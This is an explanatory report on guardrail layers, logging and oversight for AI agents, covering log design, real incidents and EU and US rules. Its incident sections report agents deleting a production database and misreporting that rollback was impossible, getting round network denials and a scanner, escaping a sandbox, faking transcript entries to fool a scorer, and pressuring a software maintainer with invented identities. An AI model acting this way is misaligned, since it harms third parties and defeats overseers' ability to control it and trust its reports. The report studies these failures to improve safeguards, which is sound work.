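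Searching a large log can be slower than writing to it. Jing's gate looked up recent approvals by scanning the whole file, which took 164 milliseconds at 50,000 lines. Reading from the end cut this to under 1 millisecond, but finding the oldest entry that way took 228 milliseconds. At a few hundred decisions a day, a log would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two, so a gate that depends on its own log needs an index.

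Privacy is a harder problem. The fields that make an entry useful, such as recipients, account numbers and message contents, are also what an intruder would want to steal. A command may contain a password, which the log will keep long after the agent has finished with it. The second record that Zhao recommends adds another copy of such data, so he suggests limiting it to the fields needed for the decision.

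One solution is to keep only hashes in the chain and store the contents separately in encrypted form. But a hash does not conceal a value that is easy to guess. If a payment is between 0.01 and 500.00 euros, there are only 50,000 possible amounts. Anyone who sees the hash can try them all, unless the software added a secret random value before hashing.

Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own encryption key, so the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the software derives these keys from one key per batch, so anyone who obtained the batch key through a court order could decrypt every event in that batch.

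Separate encryption also lets an operator delete personal data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents after a set period but keeps the hashes and verdicts, and records the erasure as a new entry. An auditor can still confirm that the layer allowed a payment on a given day, but may no longer be able to find out who received it. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying an event's key is not enough, because the software can derive that key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European privacy law; compliance may also depend on what the remaining data reveals.

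An investigator may also want the model's written reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Agent Flight Recorder omits this reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and a model provider's contract may forbid storing it. The reasoning may also misstate why the model acted. For example, a model could write that it paid an invoice because the work was finished, when an injected instruction had changed its choice.

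Readers can easily give such explanations too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three models to label which of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of such passages by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the harness had inserted a false sentence, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted it as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. Yet it flagged all 14 records when asked directly whether they were faithful.

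The model's reasoning can still give an investigator leads. If the model wrote that the plumber had changed banks, the investigator can search the stored invoice for that claim and ask the plumber whether it is true. An operator who keeps the reasoning should store it separately from the proposed call and the bank's response, and label it as the model's account.

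## Incident reports: what the layers and logs did in real failures

To establish what an agent's safeguards did when it caused harm, investigators need to know whether there was a guardrail layer separate from the model, whether the harmful action was routed through it, what verdict the layer returned, and what they can reconstruct from the records.

The answers also depend on the setting. The agents at Replit and Amazon were doing ordinary work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, and those at the UK's AI Security Institute, were taking tests for which the testers had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Such tests can show what an agent will try, but not whether those safeguards would have stopped it.

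| Case | Setting | Separate layer | Did the action cross it? | Verdict | What investigators could rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database, July 2025 | Ordinary use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The user's screenshots of the conversation; other records not disclosed |
| Outage linked to Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Ordinary use | Access controls; by default, a request for authorisation | Access controls: apparently. Request: not disclosed | Access controls allowed it | Not disclosed |
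| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test, production safeguards off | Network controls, but no review of each action | In part | At least one denial, which the agent got around | Most of the activity, with gaps and some false entries |
| Actions against outsiders in UK government tests, July 2026 | Test, classifiers off, internet open | Sandbox, but no live review of actions | No | None | 19 actions in 10 runs, but not what the agents believed |
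| OpenAI's long-running model before access was paused | Limited internal use | Sandbox and a scanner | Yes | Denied, but the model got around it | Actions and written reasoning |
| The same model with a new monitor | Replays, then limited internal use | Monitor of the whole sequence of actions | Yes | Serious cases caught in replays, minor ones missed | Counts not disclosed |

### The Replit database

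In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. It then told him that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work.

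Replit has not disclosed whether any layer checked the deletion. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes suggest that nothing outside the model enforced the freeze.

A gate could enforce a freeze with one stored flag, the same way it would enforce the rule about revoked access. Separating the databases offers stronger protection, because an agent with no connection to the live data cannot delete it. But the agent cannot repair live data either.

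Much of the public evidence comes from the agent's own explanations. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. Since its statement about the rollback was false, its explanation of why it acted deserves little trust. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback reverts the agent's conversation along with the database, so a user who wants to investigate should copy the conversation before rolling back.

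### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access rights. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the company says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions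 than expected.

The two accounts are largely compatible, because the misconfigured role made the deletion possible and the agent then decided to carry it out. A layer that applies a policy perfectly will still allow the deletion if the policy gives the agent more access than anyone intended. Amazon is right that the same fault would have exposed the system to a careless engineer. But an engineer might have chosen a smaller repair, and broad permissions are riskier when a tool can use them without anyone reviewing each step.

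Outsiders cannot tell whether Kiro asked for authorisation in this case or received it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report on the cause. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said engineers let the agent work without intervention, which suggests nobody reviewed the deletion. According to a second-hand summary by Particle.news, AWS afterwards added mandatory reviews and training.

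### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, which evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation the same day with help from a researcher at Redwood Research.

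OpenAI runs these tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The agents also lacked the products' system prompts and automatic review of tool calls. The remaining safeguards were a sandbox, controls on outgoing network traffic and general security monitoring. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

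The network controls denied one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the shared service. Ray's warning about counting blocked attacks applies because the denial did not prevent the later breach.

OpenAI's monitoring also produced several warnings before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
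- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had brought down the shared service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

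OpenAI stopped the tests after another alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in by then. Someone had received the June alert and let the activity continue, which shows the limits of referring a problem to a human. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds, which would make the process fail closed.

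### Would the missing safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI later ran its automatic review on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. OpenAI also says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

These results make it plausible that the missing safeguards would have helped, but a replay cannot show what the agents would have done after being blocked. Hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned, so a single action that the safeguards missed could have helped many of them. OpenAI reports no false-alarm rate for either system, and the June alert had already failed to stop the activity. METR thinks the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but its investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards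 were.

OpenAI also found, in preliminary results from a new test, that using its Codex harness and system prompt could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. The test changed the harness and the prompt together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Much of the benefit may have come from better instructions, which complicates the case for a separate layer.

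### What the records could show

The connection between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face became clear when the two companies compared evidence, and would have been much harder to establish from either company's records alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI service during its investigation.

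METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. To look for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They estimate they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing a small portion, partly because resets of the test environment had erased recent activity.

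About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries. The agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts, and some found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. All the false entries METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts may be correct if OpenAI means that the agents did not edit the logs afterwards, since an unedited transcript can still show the wrong command.

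The written reasoning helped investigators understand the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This conclusion is less reliable because METR had so much material that it left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception.

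### Unsanctioned actions in UK government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a test in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

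No guardrail layer reviewed these actions. AISI had intentionally allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. The agents did not try to break out of the sandbox, which protected AISI's own systems but not people on the internet. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the actions had begun three days earlier. The maintainer, who was outside AISI and knew nothing about the test, stopped the malicious code by refusing it.

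A list of approved websites might not have been enough, because agents in such tests may need GitHub to download tools, and some of the harmful actions took place there. A useful layer would have to distinguish downloading a file from posting a proposed change. AISI plans finer network controls and live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task.

Unlike most incident reports, AISI's includes the number of runs in which no unsanctioned action was found. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five, involved unsanctioned actions. This rate is a poor estimate of the risk elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.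 AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

### A model returned to use under monitoring

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use and restored access after adding a new safeguard. The general-purpose model was designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the user told it to post some results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and also published them on GitHub, following the instructions of the benchmark it was working on. In another task, a scanner blocked its attempt to obtain private solutions, and it changed its approach to get past the scanner.

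OpenAI paused access and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to something the user would not approve. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and prompt the user to investigate. The user then decides whether to continue, so the safeguard still depends partly on human attention.

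To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions in the replays. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It had no effect only because it timed out, so the low severity rating may partly reflect luck.

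OpenAI then restored limited access. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, and has adjusted the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is encouraging, but the monitor is also one of the main ways OpenAI would discover a circumvention, so some could have gone unnoticed. The additional training may also account for some of the improvement.

The safeguards also did not cover all of OpenAI's agents. The company published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. Its existing monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not research tests. Coverage therefore depends on which of an organisation's activities have a guardrail layer, as well as on where the layer sits in each agent.

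### Harms that never become incidents

An organisation can see early signs of a problem for weeks without recognising how serious it is. On 26 May 2026, agents in an OpenAI research workload used publicly exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access around the same time, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might have broken into Hugging Face until 20 July, nearly two months later. OpenAI has no evidence that the May incident was connected to the July break-in.

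A reliable case report can prove that a type of failure happens. The Hugging Face case, for example, refutes any claim that agents always stop when a control denies their request. But neither the Replit nor the Kiro case includes a count of comparable sessions that ended safely, so we cannot use them to estimate how often agents cause such damage.

Incident reports also tend to leave out successful blocks. If a layer had stopped the Replit agent from deleting the database, Lemkin might have seen an error message and continued working. A collection of published failures would therefore make guardrail layers look less effective than they are. Undetected misses create the opposite bias. Operators could publish how many actions their layers deny, but they would need to check a sample for false blocks. Controlled tests with planted violations, such as Anthropic's study of permission requests,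 are better for estimating miss rates.

The organisations that ran the agents also wrote most of the first-hand accounts and decided what to disclose. The Decoder reports that METR proposed having independent investigators establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

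## What laws and standards require today

A law on the safeguards of AI agents can impose three separate duties:

1. Keep logs, so that others can find out later what the agent did.
2. Let humans intervene, for example by stopping the agent or reversing its decision.
3. Run a separate component that can block an action before it takes effect.

An operator can fulfil the first two without the third by providing a log and a stop button but no guardrail layer. The payment assistant could then still exceed its daily cap. The log would record the breach and the user could stop further payments, but the money would already have been paid.

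The EU AI Act imposes the first two duties on systems it classes as high-risk, starting in December 2027 at the earliest, but it does not impose the third. The main US bills on agents don't impose the third duty either, although one of them could lead to it for federal agencies and their contractors. Guidance from security organisations comes closer to the third duty, but it is voluntary.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Logs | Human intervention | Separate blocking component | Status |
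|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Required | Required | Not required | Law; these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Providers of agents that act for users on large online platforms | Required | Users can revoke access | Not required | Bill, in committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for most others | Part of the planned standards | Part of the planned standards | Depends on the standards | Bill, introduced |
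| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Developers of the largest models | Not reported | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Not reported | Bill, introduced |
| Guide by six cyber agencies | Organisations that use agents | Recommended | Recommended | Narrow permissions recommended | Guidance, not binding |
| IETF draft on agent authorization | Software that implements the draft | Required, and tamper-evident | Users can approve permissions | A separate server grants permissions | Draft, no legal force |

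Rules for particular industries, US state laws and the laws of other countries may go further.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act does not mention agents by name, as *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (Help Net Security) points out. An agent's legal status depends on its use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include scoring credit applications, filtering job applications, deciding who receives healthcare benefits, pricing insurance and triaging emergency calls. Annex I covers AI systems embedded in certain regulated products.

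A loan assistant that assesses people's creditworthiness fits one of these uses, but the assistant that pays the plumber does not. A coding agent like the one that deleted Jason Lemkin's database would probably fall outside the list too, even though it could destroy a company's live data. The list focuses on decisions that affect people's safety and rights, so access to important systems does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

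Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Help Net Security considers this exemption hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. That seems right for an agent that rejects loan applications, but an agent that only sorts them by date might still qualify.

The Act divides its duties between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, which use a system in their professional work. A bank that builds a loan assistant for its own staff on another company's language model would be both. The language model itself does not become high-risk, and the company that developed it has separate obligations.

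### What the EU requires in a log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after release, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to decide what to record based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

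A loan assistant's log could therefore meet the wording of Article 12 without recording which version of the policy a guardrail layer applied, or even whether the assistant had a guardrail layer. But the article's three purposes rule out logs that record very little, because it would be hard to identify risky decisions from a log that left out the applicant's income or the assistant's recommendation.

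Some researchers interpret those purposes more broadly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that a record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log might show that a loan officer approved a rejection, but not that she believed a colleague had already checked the applicant's income. This is a good reason to record more, but Article 12 does not mention such details.

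Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs either. The Help Net Security article argues that logs that someone could alter unnoticed have no value as evidence, and recommends signing every action with a key that the agent does not hold. Its author is developing a product that does this. This argument goes too far, because an unsigned payment log that matches the bank's records is still useful evidence. The author also claims that any implementation following these principles will satisfy the aims of Article 12, but a signed log can still omit actions and so fail to identify risks.

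Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months. For deployers, the duty covers only logs under their control, and the period must suit the system's purpose, according to *Article 26*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A bank that uses a vendor's agent might hold few of the logs. If rejected loan applicants often complain after eight months, the bank should keep the logs it has for longer than the six-month minimum.

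Under Article 13, the provider must also explain how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the EU requires of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

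- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system, leave suitable ones for the deployer to carry out, or do both. How strict the measures must be depends on the risks, the context and the system's autonomy, so an agent that acts alone should need more oversight than one that drafts recommendations.

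None of these abilities requires a person or a program to approve each action beforehand. A bank employee can reverse a wrongful loan rejection the next day. But if an agent deletes data or pays a fraudster, the stop button helps only if someone presses it in time. Stopping the agent can also leave work half done, such as a payment whose outcome nobody has checked.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP warns that an organisational chart does not prove that oversight exists. Better evidence would be a record of who the reviewer is, what powers they have, which events trigger intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

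Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a check before action only for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The confirmation rule resembles a gate that refers every action to humans, but the duty falls on the deployer, and the Act does not require software that blocks an unconfirmed action.

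### How close the Act comes to the third duty

The EU text that comes closest to requiring a guardrail layer is in the Act's introductory recitals. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The daily cap is such a constraint because it is enforced outside the model, unlike a cap written only into the prompt.

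Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties. This recital also applies only "where appropriate", and an operator could follow it without a layer that checks each action, for example by cutting the agent off from the live database. A provider that relied on prompts alone would still find it harder to show that its oversight measures were adequate.

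Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but leaves the design to the provider. A guardrail layer would be one way to comply, though a provider whose agent reads untrusted documents may find that it cannot comply without one.

### The delay and the unfinished standards

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July (the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the old deadline.

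The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively, and notes that the new law did not withdraw any duty already in force. Guides written before the summer of 2026 often give the old date. Until December 2027, Articles 12 and 14 do not require a bank to keep logs of its loan assistant or give staff a stop button, though other laws may.

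Two draft standards should eventually give providers more detailed instructions. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the international draft ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers logging for AI systems. Neither was complete in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. Following such standards is voluntary, but if the EU formally recognises one under the Act, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Until the standards are finished, providers have to decide for themselves which events to log, and they risk having to rebuild their logging later.

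### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI said its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Warner cited the attack when he presented the bill, but he had released a draft three weeks earlier, and the bill is mainly about competition. It would let people appoint an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large online platforms, and would require the platforms to admit these agents on fair terms. The draft defines "large" as having more than 50 million U.S. customers or subscribers. The bill would cover the payment assistant only if it acted on a platform of that size.

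Agents covered by the bill would have to keep real-time, auditable records, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that analysed the version Warner introduced. The June draft describes records of the actions an agent takes for a user, which the user can request. It makes an exception for records the user has told the agent to delete. The exception protects privacy but weakens the log as evidence for anyone else. If a user denied ordering a payment after telling the agent to delete the record, the plumber could not use it to prove otherwise.

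The draft relies on revocation for human intervention. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would set rules that give users an easy way to withdraw an agent's authority and require prompt notice to the platform. The platform could then deny the agent access, which would provide a check outside the model, much like the payment assistant's third rule. However, the draft says only that a platform "may" deny access, so it does not require the platform to do so.

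The draft also forbids an agent to act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and it requires the agent's provider to take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance. A guardrail layer would be an obvious measure, but the provider could choose another. Independent certification bodies might narrow that choice. They would publish technical standards at least as strict as the draft's duties, and certification would create a presumption of compliance that others could challenge with evidence. If these bodies required a guardrail layer, many providers would have good reason to install one even without a direct legal requirement.

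Under the bill, the FTC could remove violators from its register and seek penalties, counting each affected user as a separate violation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation, for example after a prompt injection.

### Other US proposals

The Stop Rogue AI Act could come closer to the third duty. It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for controlling AI agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, describes guidance on how to inventory agents, verify who built and runs them, monitor them in real time, and "allow, deny, or revoke" their access and actions at any time.

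NIST could interpret that last item as requiring a decision on each proposed action, which would amount to a guardrail layer. It could also accept a switch that cancels an agent's login, which would stop later actions without checking any of them individually.

*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer's office describes a stronger measure, which would require federal contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards, which would also cover "tamper-proof" logs. Taken literally, that term would require more than hash chains and outside checkpoints, which reveal changes but don't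 prevent them.

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 9 September 2026. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks and other security companies that could profit from the standards. Axios notes that other AI bills have made little progress in the current session of Congress.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to whole models. It would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, these companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access and suspend risky accounts or uses. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. This is a strong form of the second duty, but shutting down a model stops every customer's agents at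 once, so a government would hardly do so to prevent one improper payment.

Other measures rely on disclosure and audits. A House bill would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026 to make the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Both measures concern the companies that develop the largest models, but the organisation that deploys an agent usually sets the policy for its guardrail layer. The White House accord of September 2026 on AI companies' internal controls is voluntary.

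### Guidance for organisations that use agents

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Zuplo, which sells gateways, reads this and similar guidance as requiring four things: narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, a way to stop an agent immediately, and a record of what each agent did.

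The agencies want operators to go beyond a list of allowed tools and limit an agent's permissions to the resources, operations and times it needs. For example, the payment assistant might be allowed to pay one plumber until the end of the month, but not to change the account's settings. Something outside the model has to enforce these limits, but the bank's own access controls could do this.

The guide also explains why each agent needs its own identity. In one scenario, an attacker tricks a component with broad permissions into misusing them. Because the action runs under a trusted identity, it looks legitimate in the logs, which delays detection. A tamper-evident log would not solve this problem, because nobody altered the log.

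Zuplo, which sells security products, argues that auditors will want evidence of where a control operates and will not accept a written policy alone. Zuplo has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound for any rule that an organisation claims to enforce. Zuplo also cites survey figures from Kiteworks, another security vendor, showing that 63% of organisations cannot limit agents to their intended purposes and 60% cannot quickly stop one that misbehaves. Because both companies sell security products, these figures are only a rough sign that practice lags behind the guidance.

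### Technical drafts

NIST's current drafts do not yet fill the gap. Zhao notes that AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. So a company could follow the draft fully without mentioning its guardrail layer. The other draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure only a proxy for the quality being assessed. For instance, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo does not establish how a guardrail layer will perform with a bank's own tools. NIST also began a project on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026.

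OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends more directly that a policy engine or the application's own code, rather than the model, decide on access. This is essentially the third duty, but OWASP cannot impose it. In its 2026 list for agents, OWASP also asks developers to log the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as a payment's recipient. A contract could make such advice binding, for example if a bank required a software supplier to follow it.

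The most detailed technical text is the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent authorization. It builds on OAuth, a common system in which an authorization server, separate from the agent, issues permissions that other services can verify. Under the draft, a user's click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window counts as authorization only if it corresponds to a permission from the server. This addresses the worry that an agent might approve its own requests.

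The draft also specifies that audit records "MUST" be tamper-evident. In internet standards, the capitals mark a requirement for software that claims to follow the text. It creates no legal duty, and the draft is still a work in progress. Each operator sets its own policy, so software could implement the whole draft and still issue a permission for every transfer the agent requests.

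## Arguments for and against making the layer mandatory

A law requiring every operator to run a guardrail layer would achieve little if operators could set the layer to approve everything. The case for a mandate therefore depends on what the law would require and who would have to comply.

### Five forms a mandate could take

Lawmakers could order operators to run a layer, or they could give them reasons to want one. For the assistant that pays the plumber, the options would work as follows:

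| Form | What it would mean for the assistant's operator |
|---|---|
| Prescribed component | Must run a separate layer that holds each transfer until it has checked it |
| Required outcome | Must keep transfers within the user's limits, by any method |
| Purchasing condition | Can sell the assistant to public bodies only if it has a layer |
| Legal presumption | Has the benefit of the doubt in court if it runs an approved layer |
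| Liability or contract | May do without a layer, but pays for unauthorised transfers or for breaking a promise to a customer |

*Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) proposes requiring a design in which a protected component checks each proposed action, and a second check just before the action takes effect confirms that the permission still holds. If the system cannot verify the permission, it blocks the action. Das would limit this requirement to defence, critical infrastructure, space systems and similarly dangerous uses, because elsewhere the design's cost and rigidity would be out of proportion to the risk. The proposal is a working draft by an independent inventor and has no official standing.

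A rule that requires an outcome lets the operator choose the method, but somebody has to judge whether the result is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says that no existing law or current proposal requires leading AI developers' safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

Purchasing conditions have a similar difficulty. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules includes a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this gate and the blueprint's other main requirements depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. A public body can't limit its purchases to agents with an adequate layer until someone has defined "adequate" and found people who can test for it.

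A legal presumption against liability rewards compliance, but it could also protect an operator whose layer met the standard and still missed a well-known route. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues that complying with federal AI rules should not by itself create such a presumption under state law.

Companies can also require a layer by contract. *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, recommends that companies buying agents ask for transaction caps, rate limits, and logs that let them reconstruct what the agent did. The contract would list which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it must never take. Mayer Brown also advises buyers to confirm that an unauthorised action counts as a breach. Such a contract could describe a guardrail layer in more detail than any current law, but it protects only the companies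 that sign it.

### Harm to people outside the deployment

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the tests that led to the July break-in. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) bases the case for regulation on situations like this. Operators pay for controls, but much of the harm from weak controls falls on users and third parties who did not decide to deploy the agent, which economists call a negative externality. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protection.

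Chu names four things that no current framework requires:

- logs detailed enough to trace responsibility through a long series of tool calls;
- human approval above a set threshold for consequential actions that are hard to reverse;
- liability rules for harm that several agents cause together, when no single action was harmful;
- security certification for tool servers.

The argument for a mandate is weaker when the operator's own customers suffer the harm. No law required Replit to add safeguards after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, but it announced new ones, presumably to keep its customers. The volunteer whose software project an agent attacked during the UK government's tests did not have a customer's influence over the agent's operator.

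Liability could also make operators pay for harm to strangers, but the victim would first have to find out whose agent was responsible, and a small operator might be unable to pay. The externality argument therefore supports some kind of intervention, but not necessarily a guardrail layer.

### Oversight of each action

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that human oversight of agents has to work action by action. Companies often treat oversight as finished once they have validated the model and set up a dashboard. That may be enough for a model that only labels documents, but an agent with permission to read, export and delete data could steal a database through a series of calls that each look harmless. No test beforehand can cover every such series.

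Sirkkavaara wants every consequential action to have a recorded decision to allow it, deny it or refer it to a human. Risk scores should come with a margin of error, because a score of 0.4 with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than the same score with a range of 0.35 to 0.45. He also wants tamper-evident logs and regular recalibration as tools and attacks change.

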